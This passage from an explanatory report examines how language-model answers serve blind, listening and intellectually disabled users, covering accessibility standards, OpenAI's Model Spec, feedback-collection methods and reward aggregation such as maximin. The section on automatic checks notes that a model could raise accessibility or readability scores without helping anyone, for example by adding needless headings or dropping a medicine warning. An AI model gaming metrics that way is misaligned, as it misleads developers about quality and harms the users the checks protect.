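Mentioning a disability may also worsen the content of an answer. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 ordinary questions and nine further versions of each, one for each type of disability they covered. One version of "How can parents support children's education at home?" asked about children with vision impairments. Twenty-one models answered all the questions, and another language model scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness. Depending on the model, the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the ordinary question in 23% to 57% of pairs. The figure was 49% for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

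These percentages are hard to interpret because they include only the answers that got worse. If scores varied at random, nearly half of the pairs could count as worse. Comparing average scores gives better evidence. Panda and colleagues found a significant drop in the average for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when questions mentioned vision impairment. They also found that the same model mistakenly suggested wheelchair access in answers about people with vision impairments, and text-to-speech in answers about people with hearing impairments.

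The disability versions are also harder to answer well because they require specialist knowledge. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much stronger and may make few of these mistakes. Most importantly for Lakshmi, the questions are about disabled people and don't ask for an accessible format. If she writes "I'm blind. How late can I drink coffee?", she needs the same facts as anyone else, and *AccessEval* didn't test whether she would get them. Until someone tests this, requesting a format is safer than stating her disability. The request specifies what to change and gives the model less reason to change the facts.

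### What conversion can and can't fix

Software that converts an answer after the model has written it can help people who never state their needs in a prompt. A 2026 guide from Disability World argues that most of AI's problems for screen reader users come from prompts and interfaces, and that any product team could fix them "in a sprint" (a few weeks of work). This is plausible for needs that depend on markup, but less so for needs that depend on wording.

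Suppose the model tells Lakshmi, "Click the green button at the top, choose who can see the file and press Send. Before you do that, save it, or they'll get the old version." An application could render this flawlessly and she would still not know the name of the first button. If she carried out each step as she heard it, she would send the old version before hearing the warning. The table separates what software can do without changing the words from what it leaves to the model.

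| Need | What conversion can do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No spoken symbols | Turn markdown into formatting or remove it | Arrows or plus signs that carry meaning |
| Headings to navigate by | Tag the lines that the model marked as headings | Long answers in which the model wrote no headings |
| Knowing when an answer is ready | Announce the start and the end | Nothing |
| Suitable length | Let users stop or skip | Finding the useful part |
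| Familiar words | Link hard words to definitions | Long or dense sentences |
| Useful order | Let users jump around | A warning that comes too late |
| No reliance on sight | Almost nothing | "The green button" |

The same guide lists several problems that remain unsolved even in the interface. Users can't easily stop an answer that has gone off course, replay just one part of it, or skip between sections of a spoken reply. Developers also have to decide whether the application's own voice or the user's screen reader should speak, because having both speak at once is useless.

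A defender of the interface approach could reply that software can do more than convert markup, since a second language model could rewrite the answer. *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (Jerry, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of this kind for the instructions that patients receive after a video consultation. The system stores a profile of the user's needs, such as "requires cognitive support", and uses rules to match each need to a change, such as plain language or added pictograms. A language model makes the change, and automatic checks then test whether the new text is readable, keeps the original meaning and adds no unsupported facts. If the text fails, the system tries again or passes it to a person.

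This design could change the vocabulary, order and length, which conversion doesn't change. However, the second model has to know what makes a text easier for a particular reader, and developers would still have to get that knowledge from somewhere. A readability formula can reward a text for dropping a warning about medicine, so the readability check is weak on its own and the check on meaning matters more. Jerry and colleagues haven't yet run a full evaluation with users. Because the checks run before the text appears, a user would also have to wait for the finished answer. Sighted readers might find that annoying, but someone whose screen reader keeps interrupting with partial text might prefer it.

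### What the standards ask for

W3C's main standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), has three levels of conformance: A, AA and AAA. Laws that refer to WCAG usually require the first two. Level A covers heading structure that software can detect, and Level AA covers status messages that a screen reader can announce, such as "response ready". Simple wording is required only at Level AAA. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.5 Reading Level (Level AAA)* explains that if a text, excluding names and titles, requires more than a lower secondary education (roughly nine years of school), the site must offer a simpler version or supplementary material. DAISY's *Reading Level*, a guide for publishers, adds that a site can also comply by making the original text easy enough.

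The criterion makes no exception for text that a model wrote. A chat application could probably meet it with a button that produces a simpler version of any answer, which would take little work to build. But text that suits someone with nine years of schooling may still be far too hard for Sophie. W3C also suggests ways to make text easier, such as keeping each paragraph to one topic and using the simplest form of a sentence, though a site can conform without them.

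WCAG has a Level A rule that instructions for using content must not rely only on features such as shape, size or position, so "click the button on the left" breaks the rule when the button is on the same page. The rule less clearly covers a chat answer about a button on someone else's website, the kind Lakshmi usually asks about.

W3C also publishes guidance on cognitive accessibility (COGA), which recommends clear words, literal language and short blocks of text. It would help Sophie more than the rest of WCAG does, but it is advice and sets no conformance level. Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, reviewed 33 studies and found that most used WCAG as their main framework, few considered COGA, and many included no disabled people in the evaluation.

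A developer can therefore meet the usual legal standard with answers that Sophie can't read. Disability World's guide interprets the European Accessibility Act as almost certainly covering AI assistants on phones, which would give companies a legal reason to fix headings and announcements. Even if that interpretation is right, EN 301 549, the European technical standard for accessibility, requires only WCAG's A and AA criteria.

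### Settings and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) set defaults for speech that would suit Ade. Spoken answers should be conversational and fairly short, and a long list of suggestions should become a brief overview with an offer of more detail. When a user asks what to consider for a birthday party, the recommended reply mentions the venue, guest list, food and decorations in one sentence and asks where to start. The reply that OpenAI advises against has seven bullet points.

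In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced an edition that asks models to use more judgment about what people intend. OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) attributes this to the view that style should adapt to each user's language, culture and individual preferences, with the user's feedback and context as evidence of those preferences.

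In principle this is good for disabled users, because it rejects the idea of one best format for everyone. It also relies heavily on feedback. If Sophie can't follow an answer, she may close the application without saying why, leaving the model no evidence that she wanted easier words. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

Settings could fill some of this gap. OpenAI's *Model release notes* from January 2026 mention a Personalization menu in ChatGPT where users can choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. Turning down emoji use would help Lakshmi avoid the crescent moon emoji. The notes don't mention a reading level setting or a screen reader mode. Disability World reports that ChatGPT also has a "concise mode" and that many screen reader users rely on custom instructions, a text field that applies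 to every conversation. Users can request almost anything there, but they have to know what to write.

### What asking costs the user

People can only ask for a change if they know a better answer is possible. Lakshmi may not realize that an instruction depends on sight until she is stuck halfway through it. Sophie may assume the subject is too hard for her, when the trouble is three unfamiliar words. People who need plain language may also find it especially hard to write a good prompt. Those who manage it often have to work out how on their own. Gupta and Buryi cite a study of 61 Reddit groups in which neurodivergent people found that default answers didn't suit them and wrote prompts describing their condition and the format they wanted.

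An assistant that could change its own application's settings could take over some of this work. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) describes a prototype that can explain a chat application's features and change its settings after the user confirms. If Sophie said "this is too hard", the assistant could offer to make all future answers easier. Kunkel and Doosthosseini haven't measured whether their design helps people. It would also send more information about the user to the model, including the titles and summaries of old conversations, which can reveal sensitive matters.

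Memory reduces the need to repeat a request, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new Model Spec tells models to use it for that purpose. But a model that remembers a disability can also reveal it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the message should mention only dietary restrictions. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, discusses a similar case, in which the model finds a peanut allergy in an old order confirmation while ordering food. It shouldn't ignore the allergy, but it should ask the user before telling the new restaurant.

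By the same logic, if Lakshmi asks for an email to a prospective employer, the model should not mention her blindness unless she wants it to, and she has to trust it to leave that out. On a work account, she may also have to consider whether her employer can read her custom instructions. According to Clubic, OpenAI wrote that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, but *AccessEval* gives disabled users some reason to wonder, at least with older models.

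An application could spare users many of these burdens by adapting its answers to the way it delivers them. It can detect when it is in voice mode, so Ade shouldn't have to mention that he is listening. A website, however, generally can't detect whether a visitor is using a screen reader. That protects people who don't want to disclose their disability to every site, but it means Lakshmi has to reveal hers, or at least choose a setting that hints at it.

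### When access needs conflict

A single "accessible mode" would not suit every disabled user. The directions that Gupta and Buryi tested specify headings and white space for every user profile, which would suit Lakshmi at her desk but clutter an answer that Ade hears. Emojis might help some people with dyslexia find their place on a page, but a screen reader user has to listen to each emoji's name. Separate settings for structure, length, wording and decoration would let each person choose, but would make the menu longer.

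Even one person's settings can be wrong for the occasion. Suppose Ade saves the instruction "short answers, no lists" because he usually listens, and then, at his screen, asks for a comparison of three voice recorders. The saved instruction would give him a paragraph when he could use a table. Clubic describes a similar example from the Model Spec, in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check first. If they order cupcakes for their child's class, it should go ahead without asking, because the instruction was only about impulse orders. A model that applied Ade's instruction with the same judgment would detect that he is reading and give him the table.

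The hardest conflicts occur within a single answer. Easy Language often takes more words than the text it replaces, as it did for the medicine leaflet. A blind person with an intellectual disability might need all of those words and still find them tiring to listen to. Splitting the answer into parts would make it easier to listen to, but the person would have to speak or type again to get each part.

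## Feedback that can register access needs

Prompts and settings work only as well as the model has learned what the person can use. If Lakshmi asks for instructions that don't depend on sight, the model needs to have learned what such instructions look like, and ordinary preference labels teach it little about that. Developers could collect feedback in other ways, which capture different kinds of information that these labels miss.

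| Change to the feedback | Loss it repairs | Use with disabled people so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that differ in one chosen feature | Answers too alike to reveal a need | Only with texts that were all simplified |
| A record of the rendering | No trace of who read and who listened | None in training |
| A label for each answer alone | A forced winner when neither answer is usable | Proposed but not tested |
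| Comprehension, task success and time | Liking recorded in place of use | Measured, but not used in training |
| Automatic checks | Faults that raters can't perceive | Usually run without any raters |

### Pairs with a deliberate difference

A developer has to show Lakshmi answers with and without headings to learn whether headings help her. A language model can rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for structure and jargon. Varying structure, length and reading level independently, with two settings for each, gives eight versions of each answer. The three features no longer increase together, so the developer can estimate a separate weight for each from the labels. Length is the hardest to vary alone because a shorter version usually leaves something out. Someone also has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the facts.

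The number of labels needn't be large. If a feature wins 60% of the time, its weight is 0.41, and by the information formula, 100 labels would give that weight a standard error of about 0.2. Gao and colleagues paid their target raters €10 an hour, so at 60 pairs an hour, 100 labels would cost about €17 in wages. Most of the expense comes from supervising sessions and choosing the pairs by hand. Gao and colleagues held 15 supervised sessions, some with a single participant.

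### The rendering as part of the record

Rating software can log whether it read an answer aloud and ask screen reader users which program they use and at what speed. The developer then adds a line such as "the user will hear this answer" to the prompt when training both the reward model and the chat model. This lets the reward model score the same answer differently for reading and for listening. The information is easy to store, but the developer needs enough labels for each way of presenting an answer.

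Describing the rendering is safer than describing the person. Gao and colleagues argue that building profiles of people with intellectual disabilities is unethical and, in many jurisdictions, illegal, so they trained on the target raters' labels as a group, without personal details. "Heard through a speaker" reveals little about anyone, though "read with JAWS" reveals nearly as much as a diagnosis. Describing the rendering also doesn't help with Sophie's needs, since she reads the same page as everyone else. Adding the reading level she asked for to the prompt would be useful for her.

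### One answer at a time

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a chat model on single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Its name comes from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Sophie would read one answer and tap "I can use this" or "I can't use this". Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable the trained model makes that answer than its frozen starting copy does. *SLIME* (2026) gives the penalty for each label as

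desirable: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

undesirable: λ_U × σ(β(r − z))

Here z is a reference level for r, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds to r. The penalty falls as the model makes a desirable answer more probable or an undesirable one less probable. If both sleep answers are too hard for Sophie, training makes both less probable, whereas DPO would have to favor one of them. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. If she can use only one answer in ten, the developer can weight the usable ones nine times as heavily, so that the two kinds have equal total weight. In the *KTO* (2024) experiments, the method did as well as training on pairs, or better.

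Gao and colleagues propose KTO for people with intellectual disabilities because raters judge one text at a time instead of comparing two. This might roughly halve the time per label. They also suggest splitting their existing pairs into single texts. This would take little effort but add no information, because most of the original choices were close to random and a text that lost its comparison may still have been usable.

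New single-answer labels might not be much more reliable either, since rating the difficulty of one text at a time worked poorly for Säuberli and colleagues. A yes-or-no question is easier to answer than a five-point scale, but people can still answer it without reading the text. And if Sophie rejects everything, the model learns only what to avoid, so somebody still has to produce an easier answer for her to accept.

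### Comprehension, task success and time

A developer can test whether a user understood an answer instead of asking whether she likes it. Before the model generates anything, someone lists the facts that a good answer should convey and writes multiple-choice questions about them. People who have read or heard one version of the answer then take the test. Their scores need to be corrected for guessing. With four options per question, the 47.5% that Säuberli and colleagues measured among readers with intellectual disabilities corresponds to knowing about 30% of the answers and guessing the rest.

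For Lakshmi, a task may be a better test than a quiz. If the answer explains how to share a file, the developer can check whether she managed to share it and how long she took. Time should count only for successful attempts, because someone who gives up early also records a short time.

During training, a chat model writes too many answers to quiz people on each one. The developer would instead train a reward model to predict, from the text and the rendering, how likely a reader is to answer correctly. Collecting the data is expensive because detecting a 10-point difference between two versions takes about 400 question responses per version, plus the work of writing the questions. According to *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), rigorous studies of how simplification affects comprehension, particularly randomized ones, are less common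 than technical work on simplification.

A reward based on comprehension quizzes has its own weaknesses. A reader can understand a false answer, so someone still has to check the facts. A model might also learn to include only the facts that quizzes usually cover, which would be dangerous if the questions left out warnings. And Sophie may fully understand an answer but find it patronizing, so she still has to be asked whether she wants it.

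### Automatic checks

Software can count arrows, emojis, skipped heading levels and long sentences in every answer at almost no cost, and it can find faults that a sighted rater would never notice. Most research on such checks concerns web pages. *Human or LLM?* (2025) scores a page by the share of at-risk elements, such as table headers, that break an accessibility rule. *AccessGuru* (2025) adds up the severity of a page's violations, has a language model attempt repairs, and keeps the original code if every repair scores worse.

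A model can improve either score without helping anyone. If one of an answer's four headings is faulty, adding six needless but correct headings lowers the share of faulty headings from 25% to 10%. An answer written as one long paragraph has no heading violations because it has no headings, but Lakshmi would struggle to navigate it.

Checks also find only the faults their rules describe. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026), a language model's repairs reduced the average number of violations per file from about 4 to 1.7, but fully fixed fewer than 26% of the files. Feeding the checker's results back to the model barely helped. The paper suggests that the remaining faults probably depend on context that the code alone doesn't reveal. Even files that passed might have image descriptions that are present but useless.

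Reading-level scores carry the same risk when used as rewards. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier system that penalized a text when another model estimated that it missed its target difficulty. The paper's own system rewrites Russian for language learners in fragments averaging 24 words, which are too short to show whether a full answer puts a warning in the right place. Language learners also differ from people with intellectual disabilities, so a model trained to suit one group may not suit the other.

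Checks therefore seem more useful as a filter than as a reward. A developer could discard answers containing symbols that can't be read aloud before raters compare the rest, and the model would gain nothing by scoring above the passing mark.

### Detecting disagreement in pooled labels

Suppose a developer already has a large set of labels and suspects that several groups are mixed together in it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, instead of one number. The probability that A beats B becomes

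Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. From the averages and spreads they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. They tested this on the Anthropic dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the first kind of choice alone, 0.77 for the second alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. A low value can therefore warn a developer that something unrecorded affected the choices, though it doesn't identify what.

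The spread can also change what the model learns to write. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which heavily penalizes an answer that even a few people would reject. In their test, the reward model favored harmful answers to manipulative prompts 13% of the time, down from 25%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. If listeners are 4% of raters and the model has learned the distribution correctly, the 1st percentile would reflect their objection to a formatted answer, but the 5th percentile would not.

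Learning the distribution correctly is difficult. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs that didn't, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best distributional models scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other, so they would still miss many divisive pairs.

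In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use several reward models. They choose and weight the models so that, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who chose it. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later model on the remaining errors. On four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always picks a winner could. A developer could train a separate chat model for each reward model and let users pick one.

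Ade might not find one that suits him, however. In the hypothetical vote with 4% listeners, the short, plain answer got 42% of the votes, but listeners cast fewer than a tenth of those and readers cast the rest. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same vote shares, so no procedure can recover the real groups from pooled votes alone. A reward model that favors plain answers might reflect the preferences of readers who like brevity, and give a high score to a short answer full of arrows and parentheses.

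### The maximin rule

If the developer knows the groups, it can train a reward model for each and decide how to weigh them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give priority to the group that fares worst. They choose the chat model that maximizes

min over groups u of (average reward under r_u)

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Their experiments show that a single reward model can fail a minority group. When two simulated groups were the same size, one reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. A chat model trained on that reward model beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. When trained with the maximin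 rule instead, it won 58% and 60% of the time.

GPT-4 stood in for the raters in those tests, so the choices were probably much more consistent than real people's would be. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and a 20% minority wanted short ones. The rule satisfied both groups, but neither cared about the other's preference, and a review can easily be both short and positive. Ade and a reader who likes headings want incompatible things from the same answer. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method takes a lot of computation, because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

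Chakraborty and colleagues can also sort raters into groups without knowing in advance which group each rater belongs to. They assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat. By the fourth round, this had sorted all 60 simulated raters correctly, but the raters were split evenly between two groups. A 4% minority is harder to find. In the hypothetical vote, a rater who picked the plain answer four times in a row would be about as likely to be a reader as a listener.

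Suppose the developer has recorded how each answer was rendered and knows who listened. The formatted answer's advantage over the plain one is +0.41 for readers and −2.20 for listeners. If the plain answer's reward is zero for both groups and f is the share of formatted answers the model writes, readers' average reward is 0.41f and listeners' is −2.20f. Listeners fare worse at any f above zero, so the rule sets f to zero and everyone gets plain answers.

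A model can do better if it is told whether its answer will be displayed or read aloud. It then gives readers the formatted answer and listeners the plain one, for rewards of 0.41 and 0. Readers gain and listeners lose nothing, although the two outcomes tie under the maximin rule alone because the lowest reward is still zero.

The all-plain result also depends on which answer's reward is set to zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the developer could equally have set the formatted answer's reward to zero for both groups.

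| Reward set to zero | Readers' average | Listeners' average | Formatted answers under maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | 0.41f | −2.20f | 0% |
| Midpoint of the two | 0.41f − 0.20 | 1.10 − 2.20f | 50% |
| Formatted answer | 0.41f − 0.41 | 2.20 − 2.20f | 100% |

All three rows fit the labels equally well. In the last row, readers are the worse-off group at any f below 1, so a rule meant to protect listeners gives them only formatted answers. In practice, the zero may come from an accident of training, such as the reward model's starting weights. A small penalty on large scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues use in their proofs, would produce the middle row.

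Feedback with a fixed meaning, such as scores on comprehension questions, removes the ambiguity because a correct answer means the same thing for readers and listeners. In an invented example, readers score 95% after the formatted answer and 93% after the plain one, while listeners score 50% and 90%. The rule now chooses plain answers because of what people understood. If the system knew how each answer would be rendered, it could give formatted answers to readers and plain ones to listeners, who would then score 95% and 90% respectively.

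Even then, maximin lets one group determine everyone's answers. If Sophie's group understood 30% of ordinary answers and 31% of extremely simple ones, the rule would give everyone extremely simple answers to raise that group's score by one percentage point. If the lowest-scoring group's labels were mostly noise, the rule would train the whole model on that noise. Both are good reasons to adapt answers to the user where possible and to keep maximin for when everyone has to receive the same answer.

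Combining labels in a different way cannot recover a need that the labels never recorded. For example, if no annotators listened to the responses, there is no reward for listeners to include in the minimum, so the maximin rule would protect whichever recorded group fared worst.

### A feasible study

None of the studies cited here gave disabled and non-disabled people the same chat answers, in the form each person normally uses, and measured both which answers they chose and what they understood. A fairly small study could do this.

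The researchers would write 16 everyday questions and prepare four versions of each answer, with or without headings and lists, and in ordinary or plain language. All four would contain the same facts. They would recruit five groups of 30: screen reader users, people with intellectual disabilities, people who rely on voice because typing is hard, non-disabled readers and non-disabled listeners. Including non-disabled listeners would let the researchers separate the effect of listening from the effect of disability. Screen reader users would take part on their own devices at their usual speed, and people from each group would test the rating page beforehand.

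For eight of the questions, each participant would receive one version and answer three comprehension questions about it. For the other eight, they would compare two versions that differ in a single feature and choose one of them, "both are fine" or "I can't use either". The two tasks would use separate questions so that people don't learn a fact from one version and then get tested on another. Random assignment would ensure that every version gets both kinds of feedback.

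Each person would see two of the comparisons again, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, to help researchers tell real preferences from noise. The order of the answers would be random, because Broukhim and colleagues found that people scored the second answer slightly higher whether they read or listened. Broukhim and colleagues also excluded anyone who preferred a nonsensical answer to a coherent one, which removed 13% of listeners and 9% of readers. In the proposed study, the researchers should find out whether the page caused such a mistake before excluding anyone.

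Ten comparisons would take about 23 minutes at the listening pace that Broukhim and colleagues recorded. With three minutes for each comprehension item, most people would need around an hour, and those with intellectual disabilities perhaps two. The total would be 180 hours, or about $2,200 at the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid. Recruitment, supervised sessions and question writing would probably cost several times as much.

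Each group would give 720 responses to comprehension questions, 360 for each setting of a feature, enough to detect a difference of a little over 10 points. Responses from the same person aren't independent, so the smallest detectable difference would actually be somewhat larger. The study would be too small to assess individual answers, because only about four people in each group would be tested on any one version. Broukhim and colleagues needed about nine raters per answer for reasonably reliable average scores. Matching that here would take 72 people in each group.

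If non-disabled readers' choices predicted what the disabled groups understood, existing labels would serve those groups better than critics suppose, and developers would have less reason to change their raters. If only non-disabled listeners' choices predicted it, playing answers aloud to ordinary raters would meet much of the need. If people with intellectual disabilities again chose almost at random but understood the plain version much better, developers should train on what they understood instead of asking them which text they prefer.
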